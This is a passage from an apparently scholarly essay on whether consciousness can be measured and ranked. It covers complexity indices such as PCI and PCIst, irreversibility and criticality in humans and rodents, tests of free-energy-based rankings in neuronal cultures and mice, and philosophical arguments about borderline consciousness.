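To obtain a PCI, a researcher holds a magnetic coil against the head and sends a brief pulse through the skull, which makes the neurons underneath fire. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity over the next 300 milliseconds. The researcher repeats this many times (150 in one example) and averages the recordings, so activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.

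A computer model then estimates the currents at many points on the cortex, and a statistical test compares them with the activity before the pulse. The results go into a table with a row for every point on the cortex and a column for every moment, with a 1 wherever the pulse made a significant difference and a 0 elsewhere.

The last step is to see how far the table compresses. The Lempel–Ziv method cuts a string of digits into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it forms a sequence that hasn't appeared before. Both of these strings have eight zeros and eight ones:

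| String | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001110101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 111 · 0101 | 6 |

The third piece of the regular string runs to the end, because a computer can produce all of it by copying the digit two places back. The irregular string keeps producing new sequences. With c as the number of pieces and L as the number of digits, the index is

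$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c \, \log_2 L}{L \, H}$$

H, the source entropy, adjusts for the mix of digits. It is 1 when zeros and ones are equally common and smaller otherwise. A long random string scores about 1. An alternating string of 10,000 digits still has only three pieces and scores 0.004. The formula is unreliable for short strings, such as the two in the table, which score 0.75 and 1.5.

A brain can get a low PCI score because its response to a pulse is local, or because the response is widespread but uniform. When Casali's team stimulated one awake volunteer, many areas responded at different times, and the PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a brief local response. A stronger pulse activated much of the cortex, but steadily and uniformly, so the table of responses was large but repetitive. The two scores in sleep were 0.21 and 0.23.

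### What PCI shows in people

Casali's team measured 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries:

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Healthy, in non-REM sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake but apparently unaware) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
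| Recently emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost wholly paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The locked-in patients are the most persuasive cases, because they scored as high as healthy people although they could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down. PCI also fell by similar amounts in sleep and under three anaesthetics that work in different ways. One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. So PCI seems to track whether someone is having experiences, even if they are unresponsive.

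*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) reported a larger test. In 150 people who could confirm afterwards whether they had been conscious, the researchers found a cut-off that separated conscious from unconscious states without error. They chose the cut-off to fit those same people, which makes the perfect result less impressive. In a fairer test on 38 minimally conscious patients, the cut-off correctly identified 94.7% of them.

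The same cut-off also put 9 of 43 vegetative patients in the conscious range. These patients may have experiences they can't express, or the index may be wrong about them, and they can't tell us which. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* gives 0.31 as the usual cut-off. However, *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* states that there is no established objective measure of a person's state of consciousness.

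In Stevens's terms, the results support at most a ranking of states. Light sedation falls between wakefulness and anaesthesia, as expected. But people the researchers classed as unconscious scored up to 0.31, so consciousness doesn't end at zero and the results don't support ratios.

A higher score also does not always mean more consciousness, because a response with no pattern would score about 1, well above any awake person in the table.

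### Rats and mice

Experiments on rodents mostly use a faster version, PCIst ("st" for "state transitions"). It breaks the response into a few independent patterns, counts how many more times each one changes state after the pulse than before it, and multiplies the number of patterns by the average count.

In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) stimulated the motor cortex of nine rats with an electrode and recorded the response through a grid of 16 screws in the skull. PCIst, a measure of the response's complexity, averaged 42.35 when the rats were awake and 6.63 under propofol, and stronger pulses didn't restore the lost complexity. The average number of patterns in the response fell from 4.44 to 1.55, and the transitions per pattern from 9.42 to 4.14.

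The rats' brains initially responded about as strongly under propofol as they did awake. But after about 80 milliseconds, fast activity dropped below its usual level, and the response soon was no longer consistent from one pulse to the next. Arena and colleagues suspected that the neurons had briefly fallen silent, but they couldn't check this because their screw electrodes couldn't record single neurons.

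Another group did record neurons directly, in freely moving rats. In five of the six rats, a pulse during non-REM sleep silenced neurons in the cortex for about 62 milliseconds on average. Such silences were rarer and shorter in wakefulness and REM sleep, and a burst of firing usually followed them. PCIst was about half as high in non-REM sleep as in wakefulness or REM sleep. The silences are a plausible reason for the lower PCIst, since neurons that all fall silent can't pass on a complicated response.

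Mice show a similar drop. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports an average across 31 animals of 45.5 awake and 16.5 under the anaesthetic isoflurane. The results depend on where the electrodes are. In freely moving mice, recordings from the back of the cortex, but not the prefrontal cortex, separated wakefulness from non-REM sleep. Stimulating only the top layers of a rat's cortex also gave inconsistent results.

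### Recordings without a pulse

Pulses require special equipment, so many researchers compress ordinary recordings instead, or use related measures such as permutation entropy. In a simple version, a computer notes the order of each set of three successive readings, such as low–high–middle. The score is highest when all six possible orders appear equally often, and zero when the signal only ever rises. González, Cavelli and colleagues (2019), in *Decreased electrocortical temporal complexity distinguishes sleep from wakefulness*, found that the permutation entropy of rats' brain activity was highest when they were awake and fell during sleep.

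Studies of mice, cats, monkeys and humans have found a similar fall in complexity during non-REM sleep. The review *Consciousness and complexity* concludes that measures of this family consistently show higher complexity when consciousness is present, although some studies compared only group averages. A difference between averages may be too small to classify individual patients.

Noise is hard to compress, so twitching muscles or a loose electrode can make a signal recorded without a pulse look complex. PCI largely avoids this problem by counting only the activity that the pulse reliably causes. Still, *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* suggests that the approaches detect something in common. In a computer model of the brain, the conditions that produced complex responses to a pulse also produced complex spontaneous activity. In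 real brains, suitable measures of spontaneous activity could help tell wakefulness from anaesthesia.

### Playing the recording backwards

Time irreversibility is how easily a recording can be told apart from the same recording played backwards. A film of a swinging pendulum looks much the same in both directions, but a film of milk spreading through coffee doesn't.

One can put a number on this by dividing a system's activity into a few patterns and counting the steps between them. If P(i→j) is the share of all steps that go from pattern i to pattern j, the irreversibility per step is

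$$\sigma = \sum_{i,j} P(i \to j)\, \log_2 \frac{P(i \to j)}{P(j \to i)}$$

Suppose a brain moves around a circle of three patterns, and two-thirds of its steps are clockwise. Clockwise steps are twice as common as anticlockwise ones, so each clockwise step contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit and each anticlockwise step −1 bit. The average is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a bit per step. If the brain moved equally often in both directions, the average would be zero, and nobody could tell whether a recording was playing forwards or backwards.

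In *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (2021), Yonatan Sanz Perl and colleagues applied this idea to recordings from the surface of monkeys' brains and to human brain scans. In both species, activity was more reversible in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. Laura de la Fuente and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Temporal irreversibility of neural dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (2023). They trained a computer to tell forward recordings of monkeys' brains from reversed ones, and it was more accurate for wakefulness than for deep sleep or ketamine anaesthesia.

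People under ketamine don't respond, but they often report vivid dreams afterwards, and their PCI stays high. Rats under ketamine have a PCIst between the values for wakefulness and propofol. In monkeys, however, irreversibility falls under ketamine, as it does in deep sleep. The species and doses differ, and monkeys can't report dreams, so these results don't clearly contradict each other. But they do show that two measures that both track wakefulness and sleep can give different results for a state in which someone is unresponsive but dreaming.

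### Between order and chaos

Criticality is the state of a system at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. If each active neuron activates 0.9 others on average, a burst that starts with 100 active neurons shrinks to about 35 after ten steps. If each activates 1.1 others, the burst grows to about 259. At exactly 1, the critical point, activity neither shrinks nor grows on average, and bursts of many different sizes occur.

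The "edge of chaos" is a different boundary, between stable systems, where tiny differences in the starting state fade, and chaotic ones, where they grow quickly. *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics* (2022), by Daniel Toker and colleagues, tested for this boundary in recordings from humans and macaques. Slow electrical activity in the cortex was close to the edge of chaos during wakefulness. It moved away from the edge under anaesthesia and in generalised seizures, and closer to it under psychedelic drugs.

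Pauses in firing may explain much of the change in brain dynamics during sleep. *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* (2023) reports that neurons fired less chaotically during slow-wave sleep than during wakefulness. The difference vanished when the researchers excluded the moments when neurons fell silent together. A similar silence cut short the brain's response to a pulse in sleeping rats, so several measures of complexity that seem independent may reflect the same event.

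Guevara, Mateos and Pérez Velázquez (2020), in *Consciousness as an Emergent Phenomenon*, describe the middle ground between order and disorder using connections between electrodes. They treat two electrodes as connected if their signals are synchronised strongly enough, then count how many different networks could have the observed number of connections. Their measure is the natural logarithm of that count. For example, five electrodes make ten pairs, and there are 252 ways to connect five of those pairs, ten ways to connect one, and one way to connect all ten. With five electrodes, the measure therefore peaks at 5.53 when half the pairs are connected and falls to zero when all or none are.

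Awake brains were near the peak, while brains in deep sleep, a seizure or a coma were further down. Perez Velazquez, Mateos and Guevara Erra (2019) acknowledge in *On a Simple General Principle of Brain Organization* that the result varies with the frequency of the signals, with frequencies below 10 Hz best separating conscious from unconscious states. They also note that different measures of complexity can give different results because they capture different things.

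### Comparing states and comparing creatures

All these experiments compare states, often in the same brain. Comparing species is much harder. An awake mouse scores 45.5, an awake rat 42.35 and an awake human about 0.55, but these scores can't be used to compare how conscious they are, because the human figure is a PCI and the others are PCIst, which has no upper limit of one.

Using the same formula for every species wouldn't be enough to make their scores comparable. The rat and mouse figures both use PCIst, yet anaesthetised mice scored more than twice as high as anaesthetised rats. The experiments used different drugs and different equipment, and either could explain the gap. The number of electrodes matters too, because a recording can't contain more independent patterns than it has channels.

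The maximum count of possible networks rises from 5.53 with five electrodes to about 29 with ten, which make 45 pairs. A mouse recorded with ten electrodes could therefore easily score higher than a human recorded with five.

To agree on a standard, researchers would have to decide what to keep the same across species. Sixteen electrodes cover most of a rat's cortex but would leave wide gaps on a human's. Keeping the same spacing would give the human far more electrodes, and probably a higher score for that reason alone. Choosing how long to record is a similar problem, since signals take longer to cross a larger brain. Each choice favours one species, and the experiments on sleep and anaesthesia don't show which choice is fair.

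The scores don't rank individuals, even within one species. The waking scores in Casali's study ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, although all the volunteers were alert.

The direction of change does carry over between species. In mice, rats and humans, brain activity becomes less complex when they pass from wakefulness into non-REM sleep or several kinds of anaesthesia. In humans, this drop usually accompanies a loss of experience, as far as their reports can show. If mice have experiences, the drop is good evidence about when they have them. It also adds to the similarities between mouse brains and ours that make it likely that mice have experiences at all. But it is not evidence of how much an awake mouse experiences compared with an awake human.

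### Giving a thermostat a score

The formulas will accept data from almost anything, including the four-part heating loop described earlier. There, the strip wrongly read 21 °C at minute 8, and this can serve as the pulse. Writing 1 wherever the disturbed run differs from the original gives:

| Part | Min. 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
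| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These 24 digits split into six pieces when read row by row: 0 · 001 · 1110 · 00110 · 110000 · 01100. This gives a score of 1.17, about twice that of an awake human. Reading down the columns gives eight pieces and a score of 1.56.

This is mostly an effect of using so few digits. The disturbed loop soon settles back into its usual 27-minute cycle, but runs six minutes ahead of the original. The differences between the two then repeat indefinitely, so the score falls towards zero as the recording gets longer. The same disturbance to the same thermostat can therefore produce a score above any human's or close to zero, depending on the length of the recording.

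Measures that need no pulse have the same problem. The table gives results for the loop once it has settled into its cycle, with permutation entropy as a share of its maximum:

| Measure | One way of recording | Another way of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation entropy of the room's temperature | 0.50, with a reading every minute | 0.64, with a reading every three minutes from the coldest point |
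| Irreversibility | Infinite, with the values of all four parts | Zero, noting only whether the room is above 20 °C |

The irreversibility is infinite because the noiseless loop never steps backward, so the formula divides by zero. If noise reversed one step in a thousand, the result would be about 9.9 bits per step, roughly thirty times the figure for the imaginary brain with three patterns. But someone who recorded only "warm" or "cool" would see an alternation that looks the same forward and backward in time.

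None of this is a flaw when researchers use the measures on brains, because they keep the electrodes and processing the same, change the state, and see whether the number changes. A thermostat has no conscious state to compare with an unconscious one, so nothing can show which way of recording is right or what the resulting number means.

### Dust in a plasma

*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) applies dynamical measures to nonliving matter. A plasma is a gas with electrically charged particles, and a dusty plasma also contains small solid grains. While energy flows through a dusty plasma, the grains can form crystals, filaments and helices, which fall apart when the flow stops.

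They don't claim that the dust is alive or conscious. They propose five diagnostics as minimum conditions that any living or conscious system would have to meet:

| Diagnostic | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Energy throughput | A continual supply of usable energy |
| Irreversibility | Production of entropy |
| Organisational closure | A system whose own past predicts its future much better than its surroundings do |
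| Information maintenance | Slower loss of information while the energy supply is on |
| Noise sensitivity | A response to noise that is neither absent nor destructive |

These are thresholds, so they don't rank the systems that meet them. The closure measure is written Φ but isn't the Φ of integrated information theory.

Hinrichs and colleagues conclude from published laboratory work that dusty plasmas meet every condition. They didn't measure the five quantities in a plasma themselves. The evidence is strongest for irreversibility, because physicists can track every grain and measure entropy production directly. It is weaker for closure, because laboratory plasmas depend on a voltage and a gas flow that the experimenters supply.

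They did test three of the diagnostics in computer simulations. One simulated a convection pattern, like the rolling currents in a heated pan, which lasts only because something outside drives it. The other simulated chemical spots that maintain themselves and divide. Two of the diagnostics, information maintenance and noise sensitivity, differed in the opposite direction to the team's prediction that the spots would do better. Information maintenance was +0.69 for convection and −0.69 for the spots. Closure was nearly the same for both, at 0.948 and 0.988.

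Hinrichs and colleagues blame their choice of recording. They had reduced each pattern to a single number, its unevenness across space, which turned out to track how active the pattern was. The number of separate patches did differ, with 64 for convection and 192 for the spots, but it doesn't measure self-maintenance. They therefore claim no measured difference in closure. The statement in their abstract that plasmas satisfy every condition looks too confident, because the method for checking closure failed on two simulations whose workings they knew completely.

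A working thermostat would pass the tests for energy throughput and irreversibility. Whether it passes the test for maintaining information depends on whether the modeller counts the room as part of the system. A mechanical switch keeps its position when the power is off, much as a hard drive keeps its data, and the diagnostic is meant to exclude hard drives. But if the room is included, the thermostat might pass, because the room's temperature drifts with the weather once the power is off.

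Hinrichs and colleagues rely most on the fact that nobody can pause a plasma. A computer simulation can stop and resume unchanged, whereas the structures formed by the dust dissolve as soon as the energy flow ends. They think this gives the plasma something at stake in its own activity, which a program lacks. But some living things can also be paused: clinics freeze human embryos, which stops almost all of their chemistry, and many resume developing years later.

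## Has the free energy ranking been tested?

Researchers have tested parts of the theory behind the free energy ranking, but hardly the ranking itself. Because the free energy principle is true by construction, an experiment can only test the further claims that people build on it. Three of these are easy to confuse, and evidence for one need not support the others:

| Claim | What would count against it |
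|---|---|
| A particular system is of a given kind | Its dynamics lack the required structure. For example, its actions affect its inside directly, so it isn't strange |
| The kind predicts how the system behaves | Systems of that kind behave differently from the prediction, or a rival theory predicts them better |
| The kind marks sentience | Experience comes and goes while the kind stays the same, or the reverse |

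### Fitting a model to a recording

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose a two-step test for identifying a system's kind, which should work in principle for "molecules, mice, or men". First, a researcher records the system and its surroundings and looks for the set of equations that best explains the recording. Extra terms count against a set unless they improve the fit enough. The researcher then checks whether the best set has the structure of a defined kind.

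The heating loop shows how recordings can fail to reveal whether a system is strange. Its switch holds its position whenever the strip is between 19 and 21 °C. In a rival model, the switch copies the heater in that range instead. The rival can't be strange, because its heater acts on the switch directly. But in an undisturbed run, the heater always matches the switch by the time the strip enters that range, so the two models predict the same switch position at every minute, and even a year of perfect recordings wouldn't distinguish them.

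A disturbance would distinguish the two models. If the strip wrongly reads 21 °C at minute 8, the switch goes off at minute 9 in both. In the original model the switch then stays off, but in the rival it goes back on at minute 10 because it copies the heater, which hasn't stopped yet. The test therefore needs recordings in which something goes wrong, or an experimenter who interferes, which is easy with a thermostat but much harder with a brain.

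Checking the structure is also difficult, because Sandved-Smith and Da Costa leave the specific conditions for metacognitive particles to future work. Without them, even a researcher with a perfect model of a mouse might not be able to tell whether its internal paths encode beliefs about beliefs.

### Blankets in brain scans

Active metacognition requires one Markov blanket inside another. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa say procedures already exist for finding nested blankets in recordings, including brain imaging. Friston and other collaborators describe one in *Parcels and particles* (2021). They estimate from brain scans how strongly each small region influences the others, and take strongly connected regions as the inside of a particle. They then use Pearl's rule about causes and effects to find the particle's blanket. After dividing the whole brain this way, they summarise each particle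 by a few slow patterns of activity, treat those patterns as new regions, and repeat the process at a coarser scale.

The analyst has to choose the size of the regions, how many to put inside each particle, how weak a connection must be before it counts as absent, and how many slow patterns to keep. The cut-off for weak connections matters a lot because many connections in the brain run both ways. If every region influenced every other even slightly, Pearl's rule would put all the other regions into the blanket and leave nothing outside. The number of levels also depends partly on when the analyst stops, which is awkward if that number is supposed to indicate how metacognitive someone is.

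Even if a nested blanket were found, the inner states would also have to encode beliefs about the outer ones, and a map of connections doesn't establish that. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa say it remains to be seen how well these procedures will work in further studies.

### Which square is mine?

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's most specific prediction is that their measure of the sense of agency will correlate with how people behave in the squares task, where they watch moving squares and try to work out which one they control. Kelsey Perrykkad and colleagues had already published an experiment with the task in 2021, but Sandved-Smith and Da Costa report no data on their prediction.

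A correlation would be interesting, but it wouldn't show that the participants were metacognitive. In a task with four squares, say the controlled square moves in the same direction as the participant's hand 80% of the time, and each of the others does so 50% of the time, by chance. If only one square moves with the hand, the probability that it is the controlled one rises from 25% to 57%. If that square is again the only one to move with the hand, the probability rises to 84%. A short computer program could do this calculation.

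A plain strange particle could do it too, because it has beliefs about its own actions and its surroundings. The proposed measure instead concerns the relationship between internal states and actions. Researchers would also have to estimate people's beliefs to calculate the measure. If they estimated those beliefs from the same behaviour they wanted to predict, some correlation would be built in. A fairer test would use some trials to estimate the beliefs and others to check the prediction.

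Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also predict that some groups of neurons drive the chemical signals that adjust how other neurons respond. Neuroscientists already knew of such neurons in both mice and humans, so this prediction doesn't help distinguish the two species.

### Neurons in a dish

Neuronal cultures provide better evidence that the theory can predict behaviour. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) describes the system, called DishBrain, which had about a million cortical cells, either taken from rodents or grown from human stem cells. Electrodes in one region signalled the ball's position to the cells, and activity in another region moved the paddle.

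A hit produced a predictable stimulus, while a miss produced a random one. If neurons act to make their input predictable, they should hit the ball more often over time. Kagan's team reported signs of learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions.

The cultures' improvement fits the free energy principle, but there is a simpler explanation. Random stimulation might disrupt the activity pattern that led to a miss, while patterns that led to a hit persist. The cultures would then improve without representing the ball.

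The experiment also doesn't show which kind of particle a culture is. Kagan's team decided in advance which regions would be sensory and which motor. Neurons in the motor region can send signals to the rest of the culture, so the culture isn't a strange particle if those neurons count as active states.

Kagan and colleagues called the behaviour "sentient", meaning roughly that the cells responded adaptively to what they sensed. They later stressed that this is different from consciousness, and cited people with blindsight, who can respond to things they say they can't see. Milford and colleagues accept that DishBrain may well not be conscious, but worry that more refined versions could be, and could suffer. They doubt that the perturbational complexity index would help detect consciousness, because the culture probably has too few neurons for a high score and nobody would know how to interpret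 the result.

In 2023, Takuya Isomura and colleagues made a more demanding prediction about cultures of rat neurons. They stimulated each culture through 32 electrodes, in a pattern that depended on two hidden sources. When only the first source was on, 16 of the electrodes each had a 75% chance of giving a pulse and the other 16 each had a 25% chance. When only the second source was on, these probabilities were reversed. Some neurons gradually came to respond mainly to the first source, and others to the second.

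The researchers used early recordings to predict how the cultures would change later if they were reducing free energy, and the predictions were good. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the learning, as expected under the theory if the drugs changed the culture's prior beliefs. The predictions could have failed, because the cultures could have developed differently. But the calculation relies on a model neural network whose learning rule is mathematically equivalent to reducing free energy. Someone could make the same predictions from the network without mentioning beliefs, so the experiment can't show that we need to describe the cultures as making inferences.

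Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, used the same design to compare two of the scales directly. They ran 27 experiments on 12 cultures of rat neurons, each with 100 sessions of 256 trials. Free energy fell during training because accuracy rose more than complexity did. They also calculated a proxy for integrated information, based on how much pairs of electrodes conveyed jointly beyond what they conveyed separately. This proxy rose early in training, then fell back or levelled off.

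| Quantity compared with the proxy for integrated information | Average correlation across experiments | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise (the complexity term in free energy) | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| Free energy | 0.36 | 0.01 to 0.63 |

Integrated information was therefore highest when the cultures were changing their beliefs most, rather than when they were inferring the sources most accurately. Some theorists had suggested that systems with lower free energy should have more integrated information. In these cultures, higher free energy went with slightly more integrated information on average, although the experiments varied a lot. If the pattern holds more widely, ranking systems by how well they infer would often give a different order from ranking them by how integrated they are. Mayama and colleagues say that their results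 are not direct evidence about consciousness.

### Mice that pay to know

Under the formula for expected free energy, a system favours actions that provide information, so it should look curious. Jennifer Bussell and colleagues found such a preference in mice in *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex* (July 2026). They didn't design the study to test the free energy principle, but the preference is close to the sort of behaviour the principle is meant to explain.

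In *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026), thirsty mice chose between two ports with the same chance of a sip of water. A smell at one port revealed whether the water was coming, while the smells at the other meant nothing. Knowing in advance didn't get the mice any more water, but they chose the informative port 78% of the time and entered it 220 milliseconds faster on average. They still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other.

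Suppose that water comes half of the time. The informative smell then provides 1 bit of information and the other smells provide none. If the ports are otherwise equal and the calculation stops before the water is due, expected free energy is 1 bit lower at the informative port, so the mouse should prefer it. If the calculation runs to the end of the trial, it predicts no preference, because the mouse eventually finds out at either port whether there is water. Both ports then provide the same 1 bit, and the informative one only provides it sooner. Since the theory doesn't fix how far ahead a mouse looks, it could also have accommodated indifferent mice.

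*Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, mentions other explanations. Mice might enjoy finding things out, dislike uncertainty, or enjoy looking forward to a drink they know is coming. They chose information more often when they had to wait longer for the water, which gives some support to the idea that they dislike uncertainty. About 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, behaved differently when the mice expected information. This suggests that the mouse brain registers the value of information, but it doesn't show whether getting information feels good.

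Curiosity also can't show that mice are strange particles, because merely conservative ones should look curious too.

*Information-seeking behavior in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discriminations* (Goto, 2026) comes closer to testing for beliefs about beliefs. Six mice learned to tell images apart on a touchscreen, and could answer or ask for a hint. An animal that monitors its own uncertainty should ask more often when it is less sure. In one experiment, the mice asked more often as the task got harder. But they also often asked when the correct answer was already visible, and they did not consistently ask more when the two images were identical and only a hint could help.

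Goto concludes that metacognitive monitoring alone doesn't control this behaviour, and that habits from earlier training may play a part. The study used only six mice and one type of task, so it is weak evidence against metacognition in mice. An animal might also know that it is unsure and still use the hint button badly. But the result is a reason not to assume that an animal that seeks information must know what it doesn't know.

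### INTREPID

Friston and Tononi are also taking part in INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration like Cogitate. It compares active inference and integrated information theory with the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz's theory of neurorepresentationalism. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), active inference holds that becoming conscious of something requires exploring it, for instance by moving one's eyes or shifting attention. Neurorepresentationalism holds that consciousness comes from the brain's predictions about what its senses are picking up, and that exploration can help but isn't necessary. The theorists can't change their predictions once an experiment has started.

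The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page lists who runs each experiment and who will try to replicate it:

| Question | Subjects | Main laboratory | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does silencing neurons that aren't firing affect the perception of space? | Mice | Amsterdam | Columbia |
| Is space distorted around the eye's natural blind spot? | Humans | Glasgow | York University's Glendon College |
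| Is space distorted where brain damage has left a gap in vision? | Humans with damage to the visual cortex | Wisconsin–Madison | Schepens Eye Research Institute |
| Does actively looking affect when a vanished object reappears? | Humans | Monash | Jena |

The mouse experiment depends on the difference between inactive neurons, which could fire but don't, and inactivated neurons, which can't fire. Neither kind sends signals, but according to integrated information theory, whether a neuron could fire still matters to experience. Under the other two theories, a neuron that sends no signals makes no difference to perception, so inactivating an already inactive neuron should change nothing.

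*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A mouse sees two striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side, and licks left or right to show which side their midpoint is on. With patches 40° to the left and 60° to the right, the midpoint is 10° to the right. On some trials, the team uses light to silence the parts of the left primary visual cortex that aren't responding to the patches.

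Integrated information theory predicts that the mouse will then be unable to judge where the right-hand patch is, even if the silenced neurons weren't firing. Neurorepresentationalism predicts this only if those neurons had been firing enough to affect other areas. Active inference predicts that the mouse will keep this ability, though silencing background activity could speed up its judgements or make them better or worse.

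The team therefore needs to control how active the neurons are beforehand. In a pilot with two mice, neurons in the visual cortex were almost silent when the screen was grey. They fired a little when the screen was black, but silencing them had no detectable effect on another area the team recorded. Silencing them did affect that area when the screen showed a static pattern of visual noise.

Integrated information theory makes the riskiest prediction here, because few people would expect inactivating neurons that are already silent to have any effect. Active inference's prediction is much less risky because it allows a change in either direction. Only a loss of spatial perception, or no change when the team silences normal background activity, would clearly count against it.

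The human vision experiments also distinguish between the theories. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains that missing connections should alter perceived space if integrated information theory is right, whereas neurorepresentationalism and active inference predict that the brain's internal models will compensate. According to *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, a consistent distortion in one direction across the damaged region would favour integrated information theory and, to a lesser extent, neurorepresentationalism, while no distortion would favour active inference most. None of the theories predicts a consistent distortion in the opposite direction.

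*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes the most direct test of active inference. It uses motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a clearly visible object seems to vanish when a pattern moves around it. In the active condition, people look towards the vanished object and report when it comes back. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while a computer moves the display to reproduce what happened when they were looking around. If active inference is necessary for changes in what people are conscious of, the object should reappear differently in the two conditions. If it doesn't, a defender of the theory could still say that people in the passive condition were shifting their attention without moving their eyes.

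INTREPID does not seem to have published the main results of these experiments yet, only protocols and pilot data. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by supporters of all three theories, discusses how to combine the eventual results into a numerical measure of the support for each theory.

Even if the experiments clearly favored active inference, they would provide little evidence about the ranking. They concern what mice and humans perceive, and none tests whether either species is a strange or metacognitive particle. They also don't include any system that people think feels nothing, so they can't show that a lower kind lacks experience.

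### Does the kind change when experience does?

Researchers could test whether the kinds mark sentience by comparing people in different states, as they did with the perturbational complexity index. They would fit equations to recordings of the same person awake and under deep anaesthesia, and see whether the person's kind had changed. If someone still met every condition for metacognition under anaesthesia, being metacognitive would not be enough for experience. If someone who was awake and describing their experiences failed the conditions, being metacognitive would not be necessary for experience.

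Dreams may already be a problem for the ranking. During REM sleep, the brain blocks most movement, so for those minutes a dreamer has few active states and is close to an inert particle. Yet people woken from REM sleep often describe vivid experiences. A defender of the ranking could reply that breathing and eye movements still count as actions, but people also breathe in dreamless sleep. They could also say that a person's kind of particle depends on a longer period, such as a whole day, but then the ranking can't explain why the same person has experiences at some times of the night and apparently none at others.

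## Does consciousness come in degrees, and along one line?

A sleeper who starts to dream goes from having, as far as anyone can tell, no experience to having some. A single scale would show this as a rising number, which would obscure two separate questions: whether there is a state halfway between having experience and having none, and whether creatures that have experience differ only in how much they have.

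### The case against a halfway state

*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) argues that consciousness is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases, as baldness does. A man who is losing his hair is at some stage neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and no single hair makes the difference. The paper contrasts this with being equal to four, which a number either is or isn't.

Simon (2017), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, thinks being conscious is more like equalling four, which has no borderline cases. He compares experience to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives out any light at all. He accepts that experience varies in intensity and that its content can be vague. It may be unclear whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but it is still definitely a sensation. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains blog, applies the same reasoning to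 drowsiness, since there is definitely something it is like to be only partly awake.

Simon's main argument starts from how we recognise borderline cases. For example, a man's height of five foot ten explains why we hesitate to call him tall. Simon holds that every borderline case has a description like this, which would show any competent speaker what makes it borderline. For consciousness, a possible candidate is a description of a brain whose neurons are moved further and further apart while staying in contact. But Simon thinks that for any physical, structural or dynamic description, we can conceive of a "zombie" that fits it and has no experience, so no such description can show that a case is borderline. Descriptions of gradually falling asleep don't help either, because they are compatible with a definite cut-off that nobody notices.

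If Simon is right, no value of a dynamical measure could mark a state as half-conscious. He allows one possible exception. If matter has an inner nature that physics leaves out, concepts for that nature might one day reveal borderline cases.

This argument is weakest where it moves from what we can describe to what exists. The philosopher Michael Antony makes a similar move. He argues that to grasp a vague concept we must be able to imagine a series of cases running through the borderline, which we can do for baldness but not for consciousness. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody could meet this demand, because imagining what a borderline state is like means imagining a state that is definitely like something, and such a state isn't borderline. The demand is like refusing to believe in a colour on the edge of green until it matches a sample that is definitely green.

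Our concept of consciousness may also be immature. Schwitzgebel suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that being alive was all-or-nothing and being gold was a matter of degree, which is roughly the reverse of the truth. Antony himself accepts that the concept of consciousness could change as the concept of life did.

### The case for borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He thinks most people will reject the first two. Even someone who thinks electrons are conscious must say whether every pair of electrons is also a conscious system, and if only some combinations count, the problem of where to draw the line returns.

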